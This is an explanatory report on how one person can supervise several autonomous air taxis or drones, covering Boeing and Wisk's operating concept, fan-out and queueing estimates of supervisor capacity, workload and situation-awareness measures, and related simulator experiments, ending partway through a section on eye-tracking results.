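# Supervising many autonomous aircraft at once: attention, fleet displays and emergency intervention in urban air mobility

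## What a supervisor of several autonomous aircraft does

Urban air mobility means carrying people or goods by air within and around cities, mostly with small electric aircraft such as air taxis and delivery drones. An air taxi is usually an eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Instead of a runway, it uses a vertiport, a site where such aircraft take off, land and load. Most air taxi developers intend to start with a pilot on board, but a few, like the drone companies, put the person on the ground. This supervisor is responsible for one or more aircraft that fly themselves. The supervision ratio compares the number of supervisors with the number of aircraft, so 1:3 means one person supervises three aircraft, and m:N is the general case of a team that shares a fleet.

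The case for giving one person several aircraft is mostly about money. Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), produced with its air taxi subsidiary Wisk, argues that remote supervision removes the weight and cost of a flight crew. On an air taxi, only four to six passengers would share that cost. Moving the pilot to a desk saves a wage only when that person covers more than one aircraft, and Boeing doesn't put a figure on the saving. The industry therefore sees the ratio of aircraft to supervisors as the key to operating at scale, according to *NASA, Boeing’s Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* (Daleo, 2026), which reported on a Wisk and NASA simulation of one supervisor with three air taxis.

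The other reason is the shortage of pilots. Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* says the job will be open to a wider pool of candidates than today's cockpits, including wheelchair users, whom medical rules keep out of airline flying. The same article leaves open whether a supervisor will need a commercial pilot's licence, an air traffic controller's training, or both. If regulators require the licence, most of that wider pool will be excluded, and the shortage will ease only because each supervisor handles several aircraft.

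Pilotless passenger flights are still close to the trial stage. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer EHang has made over 5,000 of them in Hefei and that its joint venture there obtained an operating certificate in 2025, but it describes commercial service as still to come. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* describes an indefinite regulatory stall in China. Wisk is still testing and has just opened a vertiport for its tests at Hollister, according to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026). Flight automation is further along. *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (Szondy, 2026) reports that a Cessna Caravan with Joby Aviation's automation flew 3,199 miles across the United States in September 2026 with no control input from the pilot on board.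 Under Boeing's timetable, each supervisor would oversee up to three air taxis between 2028 and 2032, and "many" after that.

### One flight from dispatch to landing

Boeing's document is a plan and cannot show whether the design works, but it is unusually specific about who does what. The flight it describes covers 30 to 60 nautical miles at 110 to 120 knots, 1,200 to 4,000 feet above the ground, and lasts half an hour or less.

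Several supervisors work in a fleet operations centre, a building they share with one or more fleet managers and with hospitality staff who talk to passengers over a link. The fleet manager does the work of an airline dispatcher. He or she uses demand forecasts to build a "mission intent" for each flight, which sets out the route and its timing, the expected energy use and reserve, the alternate landing sites, and the slots at both vertiports. The vertiport manager reserves the pads and gates. Air traffic control checks that the airspace has room and later approves the flight plan.

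Shortly before departure, the supervisor reviews the mission intent and accepts or rejects it. Accepting it makes the supervisor legally responsible for the operation and safety of the aircraft and gives them the final say on changes to the plan. The supervisor uploads the plan to the aircraft. Meanwhile, the ground crew board the passengers, check the batteries and judge whether the aircraft is fit to fly, since the supervisor is not there to inspect it.

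The ground crew then tow the aircraft to the pad, with the vertiport manager's permission. The supervisor asks air traffic control to clear the whole flight and sends a signal that permits takeoff, and the aircraft takes off by itself within its time window. During cruise it follows a fixed route, keeps its distance from the aircraft ahead and avoids hazards. The controller remains responsible for separating traffic and can tell the supervisor, by voice, to change the aircraft's path or speed. The fleet manager watches the whole network, for instance for weather that closes part of a route.

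Before landing, the supervisor, the vertiport manager and the controller confirm that the slot still holds and the pad is clear. If any confirmation is missing, the supervisor decides whether the aircraft holds, arrives later or goes elsewhere. Otherwise the aircraft lands and switches off its own motors. The supervisor's responsibility ends after filing a report and disconnecting the data link.

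On an ordinary flight, the supervisor performs perhaps half a dozen deliberate acts, mostly near the start and end, and doesn't fly the aircraft. If three aircraft flew half-hour trips with no pause between trips, there would be a takeoff or landing every five minutes on average. Real turnarounds would lengthen that interval, but short flights still make the job busier than "supervision" suggests. Boeing also expects that two controllers will sometimes, though rarely, speak to the same supervisor at once about different aircraft. It proposes aids such as one-button acknowledgement, but says human factors studies must first prove them safe.

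### Supervisory control

Engineers called this arrangement supervisory control long before air taxis. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, gave a strict definition and a broad one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop, meaning that it measures the results of its actions and corrects for them, as a thermostat does. In the broad sense, the computer need only process data for a display or turn a person's command into detailed actions, and it does not have to act on feedback.

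The two definitions differ in whether the machine can respond to new information under a blanket authorisation. An air taxi that turns away from another aircraft without requesting approval meets the strict definition. The supervisor may not be able to tell from the screen which definition applies, because everything the supervisor sees and does passes through the computer in both cases.

The term comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general instructions, staff work out the details, and they report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy broke the human side into a cycle of five steps, which fits Boeing's flight fairly well:

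1. Planning. The fleet manager does most of this, and the supervisor reviews it.
2. Instructing the computer, here by uploading the mission intent.
3. Monitoring, with small adjustments.
4. Intervening, when the automatic plan no longer serves.
5. Learning from the flight in order to plan the next one better.

The monitoring loop takes seconds or minutes, while the learning loop takes much longer. The workshop also noted that one supervisor and computer can serve many low-level controllers, a "fanning out" of control. Later researchers use "fan-out" to mean an estimate of how many vehicles one person can serve. The number of aircraft starts to matter in the third and fourth steps, which involve a distinction that claims about ratios often leave out.

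### Monitoring, redirecting and steering

A person responsible for an aircraft from a distance may do any of three jobs. Monitoring means following an aircraft that is flying normally in order to notice when it stops doing so. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision*, compare this to the role of the "pilot monitoring" in an airliner, who leaves the controls to a colleague but tracks the flight path and energy, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. Authorising or redirecting means making a discrete decision that the aircraft then carries out, such as approving a new route, choosing another vertiport or ordering an immediate precautionary landing. Steering by hand means controlling the aircraft's motion continuously, as a hobbyist does when flying a drone.

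The supervisor of a Wisk air taxi has the first two jobs but cannot do the third, because the system has no stick or pedals. A borderline case arises when a controller gives a heading to fly. Boeing then lets the supervisor command heading and altitude directly, much as an airline pilot does through the autopilot panel. According to the document, it may be wise to take some aircraft away from the supervisor during this time. Even one aircraft under such instructions leaves less attention for the others.

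"One person, ten aircraft" therefore describes three different situations. If the job is monitoring, the person watches ten streams of information with nothing to do most of the time, and might not notice a small deviation in one of them. If the job is authorising, the load depends on how often decisions arrive and whether they cluster. Ten aircraft that each need one decision per half-hour flight produce one every three minutes on average, which is easy if a decision takes twenty seconds. But the person cannot keep up if a vertiport closes and all ten need a new destination at once. If the job is steering, the person can pilot only one aircraft at a time, so the ratio means only that they are available to the ten in turn.

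Software can take over some of the monitoring. In Boeing's plan, it compares each aircraft's progress with its scheduled waypoint times and alerts the supervisor to deviations. The plan's rationale is that people are poor at simple monitoring. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, NASA, 2025) disputes the blanket version of that belief. The Fitts report, the old study usually cited for it, found that humans are poor *passive* monitors, and some of the poor performance comes from tools and tasks that are badly suited to human thinking. This objection raises a difficulty for designs that rely on alerts, because waiting for an alarm is about as passive as monitoring can be.

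### When the aircraft diverts and the supervisor disagrees

Authority is the right to decide on an action or carry it out, and responsibility is having to answer for the result. The pilot of a small propeller aircraft holds both. Automation separates them, so that one party has the authority to act while another answers for the outcome. Neogi and colleagues call this an authority-responsibility mismatch.

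Suppose an air taxi meets a stronger headwind than forecast. Its onboard software projects that the battery will fall below the reserve and turns the aircraft towards an alternate vertiport. If the supervisor has just heard that the pad there is blocked, has seen that the wind is easing on the original route, and thinks the diversion is a mistake, who decides where the aircraft goes?

Boeing's document is not quite consistent about whether an aircraft needs the supervisor's approval to divert. Its passage on emergencies has the aircraft start a diversion automatically, and the supervisor may override it as long as the data link works. Its passage on changes to the plan requires the supervisor's approval unless the link is lost or the aircraft is manoeuvring automatically to avoid a collision. A battery diversion with a working link fits neither exception, so if the supervisor does not respond,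 the aircraft diverts under the first passage but not under the second. A supervisor busy watching two other aircraft will often not respond, so the choice of rule will determine what happens in many cases.

In both versions, the supervisor accepts responsibility for the flight before takeoff and keeps it until after the final report. The supervisor is answerable whether they override the diversion and the battery runs low, or let it stand and the aircraft arrives over a blocked pad. If the data link fails, the supervisor still has formal responsibility but no authority, because they can no longer override anything. They can only warn air traffic control by another channel and check that the aircraft is broadcasting the code for a lost link.

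Neogi and colleagues point out that when one party is responsible for a decision and another has the authority to make it, the responsible party must monitor the other, which adds work. Airline captains have always answered for machinery they could not command in detail, but each captain answers for only one aircraft and is aboard it. A supervisor has to monitor the automation on several aircraft, so handing it a decision does not free all the attention that decision used to take.

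The same paper describes a test of this by researchers at Pennsylvania State University. They built a computer model of a cookie-delivery service with five electric drones flying 60 flights in a day, and gave one drone a weakened battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a trip. They varied who in the team had which information and when the checks took place. No form of monitoring caught the fault perfectly, and every form added to the workload and to the data that had to pass between team members. Because the team was simulated, the model's detection rates are weak evidence of how well real supervisors of air taxis would do. Monitoring should still add to their workload and the data they exchange, because checking takes time and information whoever does it.

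A supervisor cannot correct everything an aircraft does. Boeing's aircraft manages its own stability, and no human can intervene. Neogi and colleagues doubt that even a pilot could do much if the software controlling the rotors of a multi-rotor eVTOL failed badly. They conclude that a safety analysis may count on a person only where that person has time to respond, enough awareness of the situation and skills that have not faded. Adding aircraft threatens awareness most directly of the three.

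### Workload and situation awareness

Nearly every experiment on multi-aircraft supervision measures workload, the mental and physical demand that tasks place on a person. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which people fill in after a session. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration on six separate scales. Researchers average the six scores or weight them by how much each mattered to the task. The Bedford scale, which came from work with British test pilots, gives a single rating from 1 to 10. People reach the rating by answering a short series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the task was possible at all. The rating depends on how much capacity they had to spare for other tasks.

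Both questionnaires are easy to administer, but they depend on memory. A supervisor who had 28 quiet minutes and two frantic ones may report a moderate load, even though those two minutes matter most. Body sensors can track changes during the session by recording heart rate and its variability, pupil size, brain activity and where the supervisor looks. But pupils also respond to light, and heart rate to nervousness, so researchers usually pair the sensors with a questionnaire.

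Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. For the air taxi in the headwind, level 1 is noticing the battery reading. Level 2 is understanding that the reading is low for this point in the flight. Level 3 is foreseeing that the reserve will run out before the aircraft reaches its destination. People do not always go through the levels in order. An experienced supervisor may expect trouble from the wind forecast and only then look at the battery.

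Researchers commonly measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which they freeze a simulation without warning, ask questions, and score the answers against what was actually happening. Chancey and Politowicz used it with people watching recordings of two or four eVTOLs. Each run contained three sets of questions lasting 75 seconds, never in the first three minutes, about such things as an aircraft's altitude, its heading and the sector it would enter next. They also asked participants to rate their own awareness. Self-ratings are easier to collect, but people who have missed something don't know it, so researchers use the freeze to test what they noticed. The method only works in simulation because a real aircraft can't be paused in flight.

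Chancey and Politowicz note that a supervisor's awareness can drop under heavy load, when tasks compete for attention, and also under light load, through boredom and complacency. A comfortable workload score at 1:3 is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor knew what the three aircraft were doing.

### Parcels, passengers and swarms

Much of the research on these questions comes from outside passenger flight, where the work is quite different even though the terms are the same. A delivery drone carries a parcel, so the people at risk are below it, and a supervisor who is unsure can often order it to land with little harm. That helps to explain why delivery companies have so many more aircraft per supervisor. Chancey and Politowicz cite a supervisor-to-aircraft ratio of 1:24 for the delivery company Zipline and 1:3 for Boeing. Neogi and colleagues expect approvals to move from small drones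 towards riskier operations. That is a sensible order for regulators, but Zipline's ratio is not a forecast for air taxis, whose supervisors are responsible for passengers, have to deal with a controller on the radio and have few places to land the aircraft.

The operator of a military swarm typically gives the group a goal, and the aircraft divide the work among themselves. The loss of one aircraft may be acceptable. Much of the operator's effort goes into mission tasks such as searching images, identifying targets and deciding whether to use force, often while an enemy jams the link. An air taxi supervisor has none of those tasks and cannot treat any aircraft as expendable.

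## How many aircraft one person has time for

Time is the easiest of a supervisor's limits to quantify. Each aircraft takes up part of an hour, and once those parts add up to sixty minutes, the supervisor has no time for another. Robotics researchers turned this into a formula in the early 2000s. NASA researchers have since applied queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to the radio calls that one person would make for a fleet of air taxis. Both methods give a specific number of aircraft, which is easy to quote without the assumptions behind it.

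### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

The formula estimates fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can serve. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to deal with it. Their paper has "interaction effort" in place of interaction time, because most of the work happens in a person's head and is hard to time, but the formula is the same under either name:

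FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose an air taxi can fly for 240 seconds before it needs the supervisor, who then spends 40 seconds on it. During those 240 seconds, the supervisor has time to spend 40 seconds on each of six other aircraft, for a total of seven.

The same result follows from each aircraft's share of the supervisor's time. Each takes 40 seconds out of every 280, or one seventh, so seven aircraft take all of it. A fan-out of seven is therefore an upper limit that nobody should plan to operate at, because it requires a supervisor who never pauses and aircraft that need help one after another at perfectly spaced moments.

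Neglect time depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. Olsen and Goodrich illustrated this with a simple robot that travels in a given compass direction until it hits a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. With more trees, the same robot needs help sooner. An air taxi would have a longer neglect time on a calm morning than on an afternoon of thunderstorms, so the fan-out for one aircraft type varies with conditions. Neglect time also depends on what level of performance someone chooses as acceptable, and a stricter choice shortens it. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, which raises the fan-out but reduces how much work gets done.

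Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper *Fan-out* describes one attempt, in which they placed a simulated robot at a random spot, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it got stuck. These times were too long to fit the formula because, as videotapes showed, people redirected robots early when they saw trouble coming and gave them short errands because they did not trust them with long ones. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time (AT), which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, and wrote the formula as FO = AT/IT, where IT is interaction time. If a vehicle keeps moving while a person deals with it, as an aircraft does, activity time equals neglect time plus interaction time, and the two versions of the formula agree.

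A manufacturer's data alone isn't enough to calculate how many aircraft one person can supervise, because neglect time also depends on how often the supervisor checks each aircraft. An air taxi may be able to operate unattended for four minutes, but a nervous supervisor who checks it every two minutes halves the neglect time. Measuring neglect time therefore requires tests with real supervisors.

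Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, recovering the context, planning what to do and expressing the plan as commands. The first two take longer as the fleet grows, because there are more robots to choose from and more situations to keep apart. They suspected that recovering context limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots become. If handling seven aircraft lengthens the interaction in the example from 40 seconds to 50, the fan-out falls from 7 to 5.8, and the supervisor can't keep up with all seven.

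### Aircraft that have to wait

In practice, aircraft do not take turns. Two of them may need help at the same moment, or one may need help that the supervisor hasn't noticed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a waiting time (WT) to cover both cases:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each aircraft in the example waits an average of 20 seconds for the supervisor's attention, the estimate falls from seven aircraft to five (240/60 + 1 = 5).

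Unlike the old formula, the new one includes the time an aircraft spends waiting in a queue. This waiting doesn't make the supervisor any busier, but it increases the time each aircraft spends in need of help to 60 seconds out of every 300. With five aircraft, an average of one is waiting or receiving attention at any moment. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the aircraft needs, since a late decision about a low battery could be much worse than a late position report.

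Waiting time also depends on fleet size, because queues lengthen as aircraft are added. An engineer cannot measure it with four aircraft and assume it will be the same with eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit and say the formula should not be used to predict exactly how many vehicles a person can control.

In one experiment, 12 people, most of them military officers or trainee officers, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with thirteen. Each participant used one of four versions of the software, which ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds.

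Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Mean waiting time was 264 seconds for unnoticed problems and 35 seconds for queueing. Typically, an operator forgot that a drone was circling over its target, or let one fly into a threat area while the operator was doing nothing else. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, so even people with very little routine work overlooked drones that needed attention.

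One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work, but this help backfired. People who had it spent their spare moments perfecting the future schedule, missed what was happening at the time, and then faced several difficult changes at once late in the session.

Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the percentages are rough. Air taxis have no weapons to arm, and their software should raise an alert for many of the problems these participants had to spot for themselves. Even so, a capacity estimate for air taxis that leaves out unnoticed problems will probably be too high.

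### A fan-out estimate put to the test

Researchers still use fan-out to choose fleet sizes. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) calculated it for drones that inspect buildings. From trial sessions and the design of their simulation, they estimated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds and that an average interaction would take 24.8 seconds, which gave a fan-out of 10.6. Six experienced drone pilots then used a mixed reality headset to supervise simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each.

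The pilots had lost track of much of what the drones were doing by the time they reached the calculated maximum. Xu and colleagues paused the simulation to ask about the state of the drones, for instance how many had stopped and why. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. The pilots also rated their workload higher as the number of drones increased.

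Larger fleets still inspected more points in total. Each drone covered an average of 39.6 inspection points in the fleet of five, 38.2 in the fleet of ten and 32.1 in the fleet of fifteen, for totals of about 198, 382 and 482. The buildings had only 532 points, so some of the drop per drone may have occurred because there were few points left to inspect. A company that looked only at productivity would have chosen the largest fleet, even though pilots knew far less about their drones with fifteen than with five.

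By calculation, fifteen drones should have taken about 140% of a pilot's time. The pilots managed because some of the work was optional. One explained that with a few drones he could change their routes to finish the small buildings first, but with a large fleet his priority was to keep every drone safe. Less of an air taxi supervisor's work is optional, since supervisors cannot skip a clearance or leave a flight without a landing site. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 drones as an upper bound that real radio delays and risks would lower, and regard five to ten as the practical range.

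### Why early answers ran from two to twelve

Before anyone studied air taxis, researchers had published several estimates of how many vehicles one person can control. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed these estimates, nearly all of which concerned military aircraft or missiles, in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*.

The lowest estimate came from Dixon and colleagues, who thought one person could fully control two small reconnaissance drones, including their cameras, if the automation was reliable. Ruff and colleagues worked with up to four drones. Dunlap and colleagues tried four, six and eight combat drones and settled on four. A group led by Cummings estimated five for attacks on air defences. Lewis and colleagues proposed eight for a weapon that would find targets and share them out without human help, which no weapon could yet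 do. Cummings and Guerlain estimated twelve for Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, which operators could redirect to new targets but did not otherwise control.

The estimates of two and twelve vehicles per person differ mainly because the operators had different jobs. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe control as nested loops. The innermost keeps the vehicle in stable flight, the next one navigates, and the outermost manages the mission. A person who navigates a drone and works its camera must return to it constantly, so its neglect time, the time it can be left alone, is short. A missile that flies and navigates itself needs a person only when its target changes. Both estimates can be right, because the same person can supervise more vehicles (a higher fan-out) when neglect times are long and interactions are short.

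The experiments also differed in what they counted as being able to control the vehicles. In one of Dunlap's experiments, people became so used to good proposals from the automation that they also approved bad ones, and the drones attacked more non-targets. A person who approves every proposal can keep up with a very large number of vehicles. More recently, according to *GURU* (2026), field studies in a US military research programme showed that one person could supervise 100 air and ground robots, but measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

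The range has hardly narrowed since. Chancey and Politowicz list most of the same studies, along with a 2019 estimate of four to eight robots, and answer "it depends." *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) attributes the spread to experiments that mixed monitoring with direct interaction, so the results reflected how long and complicated the interactions were. In its own experiment, 24 people only watched between three and nine simulated driverless vehicles in a suburb. Coventry University, where the work took place, reports that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the person. That is a useful baseline for watching road vehicles, but it doesn't include the time an air taxi supervisor would spend on radio calls and diversions, and a car in difficulty can usually stop.

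### How busy is too busy

Fan-out is the number of aircraft that would take up all of a supervisor's time. Utilisation is the share of their time that a supervisor spends actively dealing with tasks, so it shows how close they are to that limit. In the first example, each aircraft took 40 seconds out of every 280, so three aircraft would give a utilisation of 43% and five would give 71%.

Human factors researchers often say that people work well when they are busy 40% to 70% of the time. Above that range, tasks pile up and performance suffers. Below it, people get bored and stop paying attention. If the upper limit holds, the supervisor in the example could handle four aircraft instead of seven, since a fifth would push the busy time just past 70%. The number of inspection drones would drop from ten to seven.

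The two limits come from research on jobs other than supervising autonomous passenger aircraft. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler take the lower limit from Cummings and Guerlain's Tomahawk missile experiment, and the upper one from Schmidt's 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload and Rouse's 1980 book on models of people and machines. Chancey and Politowicz instead credit the 70% figure to the Tomahawk experiment. Saephan and Sadler warn that the best range may vary by application.

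If a supervisor performs six deliberate acts per half-hour flight, as in Boeing's plan, and each takes 20 seconds, three air taxis occupy only 20% of the supervisor's time. That is below the lower limit, so the supervisor would be underworked on an ordinary day if watching doesn't count as work. Cummings and Mitchell include perception and thought in their definition, which would cover studying the display, but a computer log records only clicks and calls. Two researchers could therefore report very different utilisation for the same supervisor.

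### A queue for the supervisor's attention

How long an aircraft waits for the supervisor depends on utilisation, how irregularly tasks arrive and how much they vary in length. Queueing theory studies such waits, and its simplest standard model is called M/M/1. The first M means that tasks arrive at random, so knowing when one arrived does not help predict when the next will. The second M means that task lengths are also random, with many short tasks and a few very long ones. The 1 means that there is a single server, here the supervisor, who finishes one task before starting another.

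The model needs only the rate at which tasks arrive and the mean time that each one takes, known as the mean service time:

utilisation = arrival rate × mean service time

mean total time = mean service time / (1 − utilisation)

The total time includes both waiting and service. If a task takes 20 seconds and the supervisor is busy half the time, an aircraft gets its answer after 40 seconds on average, half of it spent waiting. The average rises to 100 seconds at 80% utilisation and 200 seconds at 90%. The last few aircraft added to a fleet therefore lengthen the wait far more than the first few. At 100% the formula no longer applies, because the queue never stops growing.

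### Radio calls for four and for twelve air taxis

Radio calls suit this kind of analysis because a person can hold only one conversation at a time and a recording shows exactly how long it took. In September 2022, Sadler, Chandarana and Keeler had 12 licensed pilots supervise simulated air taxis between San Jose airport and a vertiport at the San Francisco ferry terminal. The pilots averaged about 5,000 hours in conventional aircraft, but only three held a certificate for small drones. They supervised either four or twelve flights at once and communicated with controllers by voice, by datalink text messages, or by a mix of the two.

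The route crossed several controlled areas, so each northbound flight needed seven calls. The supervisor asked for permission to depart, to pass through the airspace around Palo Alto and San Francisco, and to land. The supervisor also reported when the aircraft left each area along the way.

Saephan and Sadler report that workload was much higher with twelve aircraft, close to the top of the NASA questionnaire's scale. Errors such as a wrong call sign or a wrong frequency were common even with four. Pilots responded considerably faster by voice than by datalink, but they also made the most errors by voice. To the researchers' surprise, workload did not differ significantly between voice, datalink and a mixture of the two. At twelve aircraft this is weak evidence, because ratings near the top of the scale leave little room for a difference to appear. Still, it does not support the hope that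 text messages alone would let one person handle many more aircraft.

This is some of the most direct evidence available on air taxis, but it comes from a small group in a simulator and covers only two fleet sizes that are far apart. In 2025, Saephan and Sadler built a queueing model from the voice recordings to fill the gap between those two sizes.

The researchers timed 1,075 exchanges, from when the pilot pressed the button to speak until the final acknowledgement. The average was 14.6 seconds with four aircraft and 13.6 with twelve, so pilots hurried a little when they had more to do. To estimate the average for fleet sizes in between, the researchers fitted a curve whose shape came from an earlier study of traffic conflicts with one, three and five aircraft. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each fleet size from four to twelve. Aircraft started at random points on the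 route, and each joined the queue for a call when it passed a checkpoint.

The table gives their results for five fleet sizes. Its last column shows the waits after a correction for the length of real calls.

| Aircraft | Calls per minute | Utilisation | Mean wait, M/M/1 | Mean wait, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 6 s | 3 s |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 10 s | 6 s |
| 8 | 2.3 | 0.55 | 17 s | 10 s |
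| 10 | 2.9 | 0.68 | 30 s | 17 s |
| 12 | 3.5 | 0.80 | 56 s | 32 s |

With six to ten aircraft, the supervisor is within the 40% to 70% range. With eight or more, a new call will probably have to wait. The model has errors in both directions, so it is not enough to conclude that one person can handle ten air taxis.

### Where the model is too pessimistic and too optimistic

M/M/1 overestimates the waits because call lengths vary far more in the model than they did in practice. In the model, the standard deviation of the service time equals the mean, so when calls average 14 seconds, a few last a minute or more. Real radio calls follow a script, so their lengths vary less. With twelve aircraft, the measured standard deviation was 4.9 seconds and the mean was 13.6 seconds.

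The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula allows for any amount of variation in service times by multiplying the M/M/1 wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is their standard deviation divided by their mean. With twelve aircraft, c is 0.36, so the factor is 0.56 and the mean wait falls from 56 seconds to about 32. Saephan and Sadler put the simulated arrival rates into the M/M/1 formula, though they could have read the waits directly from the queue in their simulation, which gave every call the same length. The correction doesn't change utilisation, which depends only on averages.

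The simulation also has a larger error in the opposite direction, because it gives the supervisor no time between calls to find the next aircraft on the display, check its position and select the right frequency. Saephan and Sadler acknowledge that no person could work this way. They had no measurement of the switching time, so any figure for it is illustrative, but the result is very sensitive to it. If each call needs three extra seconds, utilisation at twelve aircraft rises from 0.80 to about 0.97. At that level the average wait would eventually reach several minutes, though a half-hour session would end before the queue had fully built up. At ten aircraft, utilisation becomes 0.82, and the largest fleet that keeps it below 0.70 shrinks from ten to eight.

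Three seconds may be too short. Xu and colleagues allowed five seconds for a pilot to grasp a drone's situation before acting. At five seconds per call, twelve air taxis would need more time than the supervisor has. Pilots with twelve aircraft in the original experiment reported nearly the maximum workload, which fits this result better than the model's prediction that they would be idle for a fifth of the session.

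The model also covers only radio calls, leaving out tasks such as checking batteries, approving diversions and confirming that landing pads are free. The utilisation of 0.68 at ten aircraft is therefore the load from one task, and comparing it with a limit for the whole job is misleading. With four aircraft, radio calls take 28% of the supervisor's time before any switching, which leaves reasonable time for other work. With ten, two more minutes of work in every half hour would bring the total past 70%.

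However, an air taxi does not have to make seven calls per flight. Under Boeing's plan, the supervisor asks air traffic control to clear the whole flight at the start. If only the departure and arrival calls remained, radio utilisation at twelve aircraft would drop to roughly 0.27. Uncrewed Systems Technology quotes a specialist who expects that fleets will have to operate without routine voice calls, because a single pilot can hardly talk to several controllers at once. The specialist adds that current US trials with several aircraft per person take place mainly in special airspace near Dallas, where pilots have no routine contact with controllers. Those trials cannot show how a supervisor would cope on a route like the one in San Francisco. Removing calls would probably raise the ratio of aircraft to supervisors more than moving them from voice to text, but air traffic control would have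 to agree.

### What an average hides

These figures are all averages, but the calls in the experiment arrived unevenly. Two of the seven calls came at the same checkpoint, where a northbound aircraft left San Jose's airspace and had to request Palo Alto's permission to enter the next area. Each aircraft that passed the checkpoint added two calls to the queue at once, which breaks the model's assumption that calls arrive independently.

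Tasks can also bunch by chance. In one simulated session with four aircraft, the supervisor was busy only 27% of the time, well below the supposed lower limit, but at one point all four aircraft needed a call within 18 seconds. The last one waited about 26 seconds, more than four times the average for a fleet of that size. In a session with twelve aircraft, the supervisor talked for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

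Saephan and Sadler plotted queue length in nine sessions, taking those with the lowest, middle and highest utilisation for each fleet size of four, eight and twelve aircraft. Queues grew longest in the sessions with the lowest utilisation, where calls came in dense clusters with long idle periods around them. Nine sessions picked from thousands cannot establish how often this happens, but they show that queues can be long even when average utilisation is low. An operator who reports only the average therefore leaves out the periods when queues are longest.

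Decisions that bunch by chance are less of a problem than those caused by a vertiport closure, because chance rarely affects the whole fleet, while a closure affects every aircraft bound for that vertiport. Three air taxis that each need one 40-second decision per half-hour flight keep their supervisor busy only 7% of the time. But if their shared destination closes, the third aircraft waits 80 seconds while the supervisor redirects the other two. At the speed in Boeing's plan, it flies about two and a half nautical miles towards the closed vertiport in that time.

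## Keeping track of several aircraft at once

Cummings and Mitchell found that operators overlook many aircraft that need help, sometimes even when they have time to spare, whereas in a queueing model the supervisor notices them at once. Psychologists have several explanations for these oversights, and it matters which one applies, because a change that helps with one cause can make another worse.

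### Dividing one pair of eyes

People see fine detail only where they are looking. If a supervisor looks at each of four air taxis for three seconds in turn, each aircraft goes unwatched for nine seconds out of every twelve. The real gaps are longer and less even, because the supervisor also has to look at the weather, the vertiport schedule and messages from controllers. Xu and colleagues write that many control stations split information about a fleet between separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps. The operator has to combine these into one picture, and sometimes mentally rotate a view to make the directions match.

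Some checks also depend on the supervisor remembering to make them. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes older drone stations where operators had to repeatedly compare the aircraft's health readings with the manufacturer's checklist by hand while flying the mission. This required prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later, and health monitoring was the operators' main attention problem. An air taxi should raise an alert when a reading is abnormal, but a supervisor who plans to look again in a minute at a landing pad that is about to clear still relies on prospective memory.

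*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) describes an experiment at the Bundeswehr University Munich that measured how well pilots kept track of where their drones were. Five professional military helicopter pilots sat in a helicopter simulator and used touch screens to send drones to places and targets on a map. They began with one drone and worked up to seven. Occasionally, a text instruction to look at a particular drone appeared on a side screen. A pilot who knows where the drone is should look straight at it without searching, so the researchers replayed the eye-tracking recordings at a tenth of normal speed and timed how long the pilot's eyes took to move from the text to the right drone.

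| Drones | Searches timed | Median time | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.74 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.83 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.68 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 1.00 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.96 s | 0.71 s |

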